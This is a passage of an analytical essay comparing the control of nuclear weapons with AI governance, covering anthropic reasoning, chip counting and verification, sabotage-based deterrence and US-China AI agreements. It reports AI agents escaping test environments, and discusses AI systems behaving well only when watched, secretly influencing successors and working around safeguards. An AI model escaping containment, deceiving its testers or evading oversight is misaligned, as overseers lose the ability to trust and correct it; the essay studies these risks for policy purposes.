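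If everyone always died in a nuclear war, the same assumptions would leave us with no evidence from peace. If one person in ten survived, that evidence would still favour the safer hypothesis by about 11 to 1. In general, a war that leaves half of humanity alive can weaken the evidence by at most a factor of two. Under the self-indication assumption, or if ours is the only inhabited planet, it does not weaken the evidence at all.

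Someone could get a larger effect by narrowing the pool further, for example to people with time to read about existential risk, who might be rare after a nuclear war. But the result would then mostly reflect the choice of pool.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropically Blind* raises a puzzle about people born after the Cold War, whose existence may have depended on its peaceful end. A woman who was 20 in 1962 was alive before the danger, so she resembles the player who picked up a gun and survived. Her grandson was born only after the danger had passed. If the anthropic shadow were real for him but not for her, they could read the same archives and still have to disagree about how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. That seems absurd, which is a reason to think Thomas is right about Jack and Jill.

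The shadow affects most of the Cold War's near misses even less, since one torpedo from B-59 or one explosion at Goldsboro would probably have left nearly everyone alive to record it. The record of no nuclear attacks since 1945 is therefore almost undistorted. The shadow doesn't affect the world wars at all, since they happened and most people lived through them.

### "We've been fine before"

Popular versions of the anthropic shadow argument are much bolder than those in the academic papers. The LessWrong post *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* argues that we see the past through "alive-tinted glasses", using nuclear war as an example. Another LessWrong post, *We live in the luckiest timeline*, argues that survivorship bias has distorted our view of existential risk. A reader objected that its examples were very unlikely to have caused extinction. The author replied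 that nobody can be confident about that, because there has never been a nuclear war or a pandemic of that kind.

The argument fails despite this reply. Suppose a nuclear war had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a 90 percent chance of killing half. On average, 45 percent of humanity would have survived instead of 50 percent. In the example with 1,000 planets, if that chance applied to each war separately, peace would favour the safer hypothesis by about 46 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

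Survivors can therefore learn from having survived, but 81 years without nuclear war are too few to rule out a worrying yearly risk. People who distrust the argument from survival would do better to point to the shortness of this record than to rely on anthropic reasoning. The argument from luck does not depend on the anthropic shadow either, because its evidence comes from archives and witnesses.

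Some critics accuse optimists about AI of survivorship bias. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has compared AI to jet aircraft, which engineers made reliable through years of gradual improvement. The critics argue that both men can cite these examples only because no earlier technology killed everyone.

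This is weak as a claim about selection. Electric lighting and jet aircraft could not have ended humanity, so we would know if they had gone badly wrong, just as we know about leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide. Leaving those three out of the list is ordinary cherry-picking, which anyone can correct by making a fuller list.

A better objection to the comparison with aircraft is that aviation became safe partly because people could study each crash, whereas nobody would be left to study an accident that killed everyone. After two Comets, early British jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, investigators recovered the wreckage of one and repeatedly pressurised an intact Comet in a water tank until its cabin split. They traced the failures to metal fatigue, and later designers used the findings.

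## Comparisons of nuclear control with the governance of AI

What people learned from surviving the nuclear age may not apply to AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed the scholars who think some of it does. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She dropped works that hardly engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued that existing treaties should cover AI weapons. That left 43, on four problems:

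- how societies first try to control a new technology, as with Szilard's secrecy and the Baruch Plan
- how rival powers can compete without a catastrophe, which brings in arms races and deterrence
- what international agencies and treaties could do, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model
- how a country can regulate AI safety at home, drawing on the rules for nuclear power plants and the law on who pays for accidents

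Critics often say that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that researchers use it in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike. Deterrence theory gives them precise terms for describing how an AI race would differ from a nuclear one. They learn what to avoid from plans that failed and from successful ones that would not transfer to AI. The radical proposals of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss radical proposals now.

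She is right about this, though her selection rules favoured the conclusion. Someone who decided that nuclear history had nothing to offer would have had little reason to study a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it. Her finding is also modest. The Baruch Plan may make it respectable to propose international ownership of AI chips, but the plan failed. Repeating a success is harder than learning from one, because the conditions that made it possible have to be present again.

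### Counting chips

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium or plutonium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent.

We can work out a figure for chips to set beside the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium for a first bomb:

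chips needed = total computation / (useful speed of one chip × training time)

American lawmakers have used 10^26 operations as a threshold for the most advanced models. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and inspectors could count them exactly. But they give off no radiation and are easy to smuggle. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, of the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough for almost five such runs if one developer had them all.

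Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. They have rented data centres abroad, combined older chips and quickly copied advances from American laboratories, according to Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, a summary of an article by the writer Sebastian Mallaby. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

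The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much since 1945, but the number of chips needed for a given AI system keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a system that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 450 in four. Controls on chips can therefore hold back a country that wants the most powerful current system, but can only delay one that would accept a system as capable as last year's.

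The finished model is even harder to control. It consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the theft doesn't show up in an inventory as missing plutonium would. The essay on Minval, a translation of a September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, treats this lack of traceability as a basic difference between the two technologies. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the same article, adds that people can adapt a model once they have it. Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of chips, so a thief without them could do less with it.

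### Companies instead of governments

Governments built nuclear weapons and have always kept them. Private companies build most advanced AI, and the essay published on Minval says these companies move faster than governments can regulate them. Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Both make decisions that could harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can remove him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while a chief executive answers to investors.

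Gibbons also contrasts how the two technologies are guarded. The American military aims for "surety", meaning that its nuclear weapons are safe, secure and always under its control, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as possible. She cites the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July as evidence that surety would be much harder to achieve for AI even if companies tried. She wants the same rules and oversight for every company because she does not think relying on goodwill is sound policy.

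These are good reasons to regulate companies, but private ownership doesn't rule out an international agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants more than 200 times in a normal year. American chemical manufacturers supported the convention. A government also has far more power over a company on its own territory than over a foreign government, and only a handful of companies can train the leading models.

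Governments may have to regulate AI at home before they can reach agreements abroad, however. In 1946 Congress put nuclear materials under government control, so American negotiators could offer to give up something their government owned. A government can't credibly promise a rival that its AI companies will hold back if it has no power to make them. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast from two nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come first. Several studies in Hatz's fourth group suggest how this could be done. One would have developers show in advance that their systems keep certain risks below a set level, as nuclear plant operators must. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, which makes sense because a domestic regulator does not need a rival's consent.

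### Before any Hiroshima

The essay on Minval argues that AI has not yet caused the kind of event that turns fear into political action. AI systems have broken out of test environments at several companies, which worried officials in Washington, but they have not caused large-scale harm. The public has little experience of the danger, so such incidents are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight.

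Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons impossible to deny, but the Baruch Plan still failed and the first treaty took 18 years.

Governments have sometimes acted without a disaster to prompt them. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely in battle. Few armies badly wanted these lasers, so they were easy to give up. A better parallel may be nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. It has never happened, the evidence comes from climate models, and scientists still dispute how bad it would be. Gorbachev nevertheless said later that this research had influenced him. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, prefers this comparison for AI and warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking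 behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race.

A demonstrated disaster therefore helps less than one might expect, and leaders can act without one. But limits on AI would mean giving up far more than a ban on blinding lasers does, and governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the limits are worth it.

### When a rival is also in danger

By 1963 both superpowers expected to suffer terrible losses in a nuclear war even if they won, but governments today disagree about whether winning an AI race would be safe.

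Kluth uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe the race. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and he thinks the Cold War superpowers did. He doubts that AI rivals will, because the technology is changing too fast for their relations to settle. He thinks the race is more like two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

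Which game they are playing depends on what they think of the danger. To use invented numbers, suppose a government values winning the race at 100, shared restraint at 60 and losing control of its own system at −100. If *p* is the chance that the winning system escapes control, racing while the rival holds back is worth:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 100 − 200*p*

A government that puts *p* at 10 percent expects 80 from racing and would break an agreement if it could. At 30 percent, it expects 40 and would rather keep the agreement, provided it knows its rival is keeping it too. In this example, the government's preference changes at 20 percent. Above that, inspections may be enough to hold an agreement together, but below it a government would also have to fear punishment.

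The dispute over AI risk is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Kluth quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and adds that as long as Beijing is slightly behind, it sees no way to slow down without losing. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and see the benefits of collective restraint.

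If China catches up, serious talks may become easier, but the race may also become more dangerous. Rough parity helped the superpowers agree on numbers of missiles. But in a model by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Spending on safety could sometimes raise the overall risk in the same model, because it encouraged developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

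### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, proposed an international authority modeled on the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would cover only projects above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed and secured them. Countries would still decide questions such as what an AI system may say. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) report in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide.

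Horowitz and Kahn object to the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, which is the bargain the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers. Dangerous AI is much harder to separate from useful AI, because the same model may write software for a bank and help someone attack one. Other objections recur in the studies Hatz reviewed: the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI changes faster than an international institution can.

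The last of these looks serious given the IAEA's history. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, it opened in 1957, and it did not begin inspecting all of a country's nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1970s. It did not look properly for undeclared sites until the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 forced it to. An AI agency that developed at that pace would be writing rules for systems that had gone out of use years earlier.

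An even larger problem is that the IAEA's main job is to stop countries without nuclear weapons from building them. It never limited the American or Soviet arsenals. The two countries did that through separate treaties and checked each other's arsenals themselves. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency closely modeled on the IAEA would mostly inspect other countries.

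Supporters could reply that keeping dangerous AI from spreading is worth doing anyway. The essay on Minval describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with good enough domestic rules could own powerful chips. A related plan by Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", would add a reward by having members share the benefits of AI widely. Members would also regulate their own developers and jointly restrict supplies to countries outside the arrangement. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries outside it might resent the members for writing rules that suit themselves.

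Many of the researchers in Hatz's review would rather combine parts of several institutions. An agency that set common standards and tested models could start small and would need less intrusive powers. That seems achievable, but the agency would be closer to an international standards body than to the inspectorate most people imagine when they hear "an IAEA for AI". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, judges traditional arms control unsuited to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and suggests an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

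### Inspecting the work that chips do

Agreements between the two leading powers would need something more like the missile treaties. Mauricio Baker studied those treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and concluded that checking an AI treaty need not be harder than what nuclear inspectors had managed, if governments prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to check what chips had done without exposing secrets. They would also need a partial inspection system early on, with the legal powers and habits of cooperation to fill its gaps quickly once leaders wanted to.

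Yonadav Shavit described how such checks could work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, also from 2023:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that they know who owns them.
2. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and the settings.
4. Inspectors collect the snapshots from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training, to see whether the developer's record really produces those weights.

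Inspectors can detect a violation by checking a small random sample of chips. If a country uses 10 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who check *n* chips have a 0.9^*n* chance of missing the run, which is about 4 percent for 30 chips. If it uses only 1 percent of its chips, inspectors would miss the run 74 percent of the time with 30 checks, but 5 percent of the time with 300.

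The developer could keep its secrets by giving inspectors a digital fingerprint of the weights instead of the weights, and by having a computer that both sides trust repeat the training in a sealed room. New START's inspectors similarly counted warheads that stayed under covers. These measures would make the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, which helped defeat the Baruch Plan, much less severe, but they wouldn't remove it.

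Inspectors who sample only declared chips will not find undeclared ones, however many they check. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991. Hiding AI development also gets easier over time, because a secret site needs fewer chips each year. In 2025, Baker and several colleagues partly addressed this by proposing six largely independent layers of checks. Some use security features inside the chips, some use separate monitoring devices, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. A country would have to defeat all six layers at once to avoid detection. But Baker's group added that many of these tools did not exist yet or had not faced a serious attempt to fool them.

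Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were used for. The INF Treaty avoided a similar problem by banning a whole class of missile. A ban on a whole class of advanced chips is unlikely, since companies use the same ones to recommend films and design drugs. Alan Hickey, who draws on the INF Treaty in a paper that Hatz reviews, therefore recommends developing technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones.

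*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses how much AI could add to a state's power. If that is right, a country would gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a missile agreement, and inspection would have to be better too. Baker's comparison gives some reason to think it could be, but that depends on years of work that governments have barely begun.

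### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot agree on inspections might still restrain each other by threats. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think a state that controlled superintelligence could dominate the others and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone, so rivals would have strong reasons to stop it in either case.

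Those rivals could start by spying on the project. If it looked threatening, they could secretly interfere with the training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. A government that expected this would have little reason to attempt the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. They want governments to keep it stable by making the steps of escalation clear to each other and building data centres away from cities.

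Cold War deterrence threatened punishment after an attack that nobody could mistake. MAIM, despite being named after mutual assured destruction, depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so a government must judge from outside how close its rival is. Its threat is useless if it waits too long, but if it acts too soon, it attacks another country over an ordinary commercial product. Cold War false alarms lasted minutes and ended when radars showed an empty sky, but there is no similar check to rule out a secret AI project.

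The historical parallel is the use of force against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, with mixed results. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. None of the three countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy was worried about China's bomb programme and had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about stopping it. Khrushchev was not interested, the United States did not attack, and China tested its bomb a year later.

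Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that MAIM only needs to make the race look less attractive. A rival that might lose a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars has some reason to hold back, even if it thinks an attack unlikely. Cold War deterrence also rested on threats that leaders might never have carried out. But that deterrence became more stable when submarines made each side's weapons hard to destroy. MAIM works only if data centres stay easy to destroy, and every government has a reason to hide, bury or disperse its own. The ABM Treaty kept both sides vulnerable to missiles, and MAIM would probably need a similar agreement, so it can supplement negotiation but is a poor replacement for it.

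A different proposal in Hatz's review also borrows from the theory of nuclear deterrence, but it would keep the peace by protecting data centres instead of threatening them. Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could live together fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

### What governments have agreed

Diplomatic agreements have so far been much more modest than any of these plans. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The next step came in September 2026, when Trump met Xi in Washington. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting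 AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, although the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

The purpose of the 1963 hotline was obvious, but the announcement of the AI channel gave no date for opening it and did not define which incidents call for its use or what information each side must share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack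 that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side.

A channel like this could be valuable because the victim of a cyberattack by a runaway AI system might easily mistake it for an attack by the other government, much as Soviet or American officers might have mistaken an accident for a first strike. A prompt warning would help if the other side believed it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

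At home, the United States has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives American negotiators little to offer China in return for limits on Chinese companies.

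In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue with China should also lead to an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). There is a nuclear precedent for such an exchange. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing more complex technology required more trust and technical cooperation, because each side risked revealing secrets. General advice about testing AI should be easy to exchange, but sharing tests of the most dangerous abilities could show a rival how to build them.

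Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). On Bessent's account, the new agreement goes well beyond the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither country can tell from outside, such as from satellite photographs of a drone, whether a person approved the other's strike. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly broke it.

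Chips remain the main dispute. The new American restrictions came three days before the meeting, and China threatened to retaliate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the talks. Mallaby wants a bargain in which Washington would drop its chip controls and Beijing would help it keep advanced AI away from dangerous groups and states. This would resemble the superpowers' cooperation on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which served both while they continued to compete. But it would also mean giving up control of chips, the one part of AI development that outsiders can count, before anyone has built the inspections that depend on them.

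## What surviving nuclear weapons says about surviving AI

People who propose a nuclear-style bargain over chips think that methods of controlling nuclear weapons can carry over to AI. The argument from survival assumes that the outcome will carry over too. To get from past outcomes to a probability, we have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases we compare the new one to. An insurer setting a rate for a smoker who cycles to work can look up thousands of similar people, but still has to decide whether the smoking or the cycling matters more. With AI, there are very few cases to compare, and people disagree about how to classify them.

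### Counting the cases

Laplace's rule works for successes as well as failures. If dangers have ended well *s* times out of *n*, the chance that the next one ends well is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The First World War, the Second World War and the Cold War all ended well if ending well means that civilisation survived. The rule then gives a 4 in 5 chance that the next threat will end well. If ending well means that people prevented the disaster, only the Cold War counts, because both world wars happened, and the rule gives a 2 in 5 chance.

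The count of survivals is relevant to a global AI catastrophe, because people could rebuild after one. For an existential catastrophe, the count of preventions is the better guide, because the only way to survive one is to prevent it.

Even a 4 in 5 chance that civilisation survives leaves a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, twice the 10 percent that the researcher who resigned from Anthropic gave as a minimum for AI wiping out humanity. But most of that 20 percent comes from the rule rather than from history, because the rule gives even odds before it has any cases, and three cases can't move it far. The central 90 percent range is 47 to 99 percent for the first count and 10 to 75 percent for the second, so the two overlap widely.

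The rule also treats each case as a separate trial, and these three were not separate. The Second World War grew out of the settlement of the First, and the Cold War out of the settlement of the Second. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both served in the war that ended in 1945. Grouping the cases differently gives different answers:

| How to count | Ended well | Chance that the next one ends well |
|---|---|---|
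| Three dangers, and civilisation survived | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Only the Cold War counts, since earlier armies could not have ended humanity | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| The world wars were one long conflict that nobody prevented, and the Cold War was a success | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Three dangers, and people prevented the disaster | 1 of 3 | 40% |

All four counts are defensible, and all four treat the nuclear danger as over, which it isn't.

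A bigger class does not solve the problem, because people can choose one to suit their conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they point to risks that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replies with predicted disasters that never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K bug, and adds Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Y2K is a doubtful example, since programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand. The review also allows that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

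In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a much grimmer reference class. He points out that European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and that better technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* replace the Neanderthals. If the arrival of AI resembles meetings between a weaker group and a much more capable one, the historical record is terrible.

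AI fits each of these classes in some respects, but counting past cases can't show which respects matter. Finding that out requires asking why those cases ended as they did and whether the same causes are present now.

### Why the experience might carry over

People react to danger, and their reactions change how dangerous it is. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. India's nuclear test in 1974 led supplier countries to tighten their controls on nuclear exports. The American armed forces put two-person rules and coded locks on nuclear weapons, even though these could slow a launch in wartime. Forecasts that assume nobody will respond to a danger will usually be too gloomy.

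Arrangements that look fragile can also last. In more than fifty years, only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though any member could leave. Since the 1950s, deterrence has depended on hostile governments judging each other correctly, often with bad information.

The most persuasive consideration for me-too pessimists about AI is a test of hindsight. A careful person in 1950 who was told some of what the archives now show might well have put the chance of a nuclear war by 2026 at 80 percent. That person would have heard that the world's stockpiles would reach about 70,000 warheads, that a simulated attack would appear on live warning screens, and that an exhausted submarine captain would probably call for his nuclear torpedo. Someone who said 20 percent would have given the actual outcome, no nuclear war, four times the probability.

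Lists of flaws mislead because investigators record the barriers that failed and say much less about those that held. During the false alarm of November 1979, for example, the satellites were working normally and detected no missiles. People who judge AI by its published failures could be making the same mistake. But peace since 1950 is a single outcome that could also be the result of luck, so this argument is only a reason to lower a very high estimate of the risk.

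People also react more readily to dangers they can see. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that governments in the world wars could make industries do what they wanted because everyone understood there was an emergency. He said that AI had so far produced only "a line on a graph".

### Why it might not

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists ten ways in which superhuman AI would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. The most important difference is that a bomb does not make plans. Nearly every nuclear safeguard has relied on this. Warheads stay under their covers while inspectors count them, and a locked bomb does not try to find the code. An AI system with its own goal might look for ways around anything that blocked that goal. It could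 also copy itself, improve itself and be more intelligent than the people guarding it.

Other items on the list compare AI in its early years with nuclear weapons after decades of experience. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the major powers treat nuclear war as unacceptable. That is broadly true now, but in 1953 Dulles was trying to break down the distinction between atomic and ordinary weapons. They also write that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be, but the American test that showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted. Differences like these may shrink as people learn more about AI.

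They concede that AI might be easier because AI systems could help with safety research and developers can choose how to build a system, whereas nobody chose the physics of a reactor. They expect little from either advantage, because researchers have no good way to tell a correct solution from a wrong one and nobody yet understands these systems well enough to make the design choices that matter.

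Another difference is how much time there is to fix safety problems. The United States kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs for seven years after Goldsboro, and no accidental nuclear explosion occurred. Nuclear weapons also stay in service for decades, so a safety device can remain useful for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a precaution that works on one model may not work on its successor.

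Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive point is that humanity gets only one attempt at superhuman AI, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

Critics answer that the first superhuman system will have predecessors. Lawfare's review of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle what happens before that system arrives. A passage in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* responds to an analogy in which a town tests a man called Bob as a mock dictator and then makes him the real one. It argues that in practice there would be many generations of Bobs, each more capable than the last and each working in the real world, with real consequences when something went wrong. It concedes that different generations might feel some affinity and secretly influence one another.

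The disagreement is about whether the failures of weaker AI systems resemble those of stronger ones. If they do, developers can practise on weaker systems, as engineers did with aircraft. The nuclear record is little help here, because a switch does not behave differently when it is being tested, so its test results are a fair sample of how it will behave in use. An AI system might pass every test only because it was too weak to misbehave or could tell that people were watching. Practice on weaker systems is therefore useful, but how useful depends on whether researchers can learn to recognise when a system is behaving well only for those reasons.

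### "Easy nukes"

Humanity survived the nuclear age partly because physics makes the material for a bomb hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but persuading other physicists not to publish would have meant explaining the danger, and each explanation would have spread the idea. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the banned physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Once bombs began destroying cities, governments could have confiscated glass and batteries and searched homes for them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil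 wars until society is too poor to make another bomb.

Most successes of the nuclear age would have been impossible in that world. Inspectors would have had no large plants to watch, and the threat of retaliation would not have stopped a lone extortionist with a battery.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he says humanity has avoided one through luck rather than particular care or wisdom. The thought experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that physics made it possible to control nuclear weapons but people still had to control them. Without their efforts, there might now be a dozen to twenty nuclear powers. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim to know that it contains one.

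The cost of computation limits who can build leading AI models, much as the difficulty of making plutonium limits who can build nuclear weapons. Training a leading model is still expensive, so AI is closer to real nuclear weapons than to ones that are easy to make. But if the computation needed keeps halving at the pace Epoch AI estimated, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in less than seven years. By then the world would also have stronger AI systems, and might have better defences. If the defences did not keep up, small groups could acquire a dangerous capability that only a few companies have today.

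### Four routes to safety

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive for thousands of years after inventing AI. Three have some parallel in the history of weapons, but the parallel for the fourth, alignment, is remote.

| Route | What it requires | Nearest counterpart in history |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium |
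| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Bans on chemical and biological weapons and on nuclear tests above ground |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity | West Germany and Japan after 1945 |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Warning checks, coded locks and inspections |

Nuclear weapons are a weaker parallel for a technical plateau in AI than they appear. Physics limited who could build bombs but not how powerful they became. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

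West Germany and Japan show that dangerous powers can come to want different things, but they changed after total defeat and under foreign occupation. People would not have an occupier's control over an AI system more capable than themselves.

Oversight has a closer counterpart in nuclear safeguards, but their record covers only 81 years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks accumulate, so safety over thousands of years has to be almost perfect. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent, which the nuclear record is far too short to rule out, adds up to 63 percent over a thousand years. Nuclear safeguards also did not have to control weapons that resisted them.

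Bans have the most precedents. Cappelen and colleagues mention the end of chattel slavery, the taboo against human cloning and the agreements on chemical weapons. They also think accidents can lead to bans, and cite the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937, and Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Neither technology declined solely because of an accident. Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, and American power companies had been cancelling reactors for several years. Cappelen and colleagues add that car crashes kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most polluting machines. None of their precedents has lasted nearly a thousand years, though a ban that lasted fifty would still be valuable.

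To estimate the overall risk, they multiply the chances that each route fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If every route has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. If every route has a 10 percent chance, it is 66 percent. In another of their examples, the routes in the table have chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent

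If someone doubled their estimate of the chance of a ban from 20 to 40 percent because of the history of arms control, the estimated risk would fall to 16.2 percent. Much of the risk remains even on a generous reading of history, because history is mainly relevant to bans and oversight.

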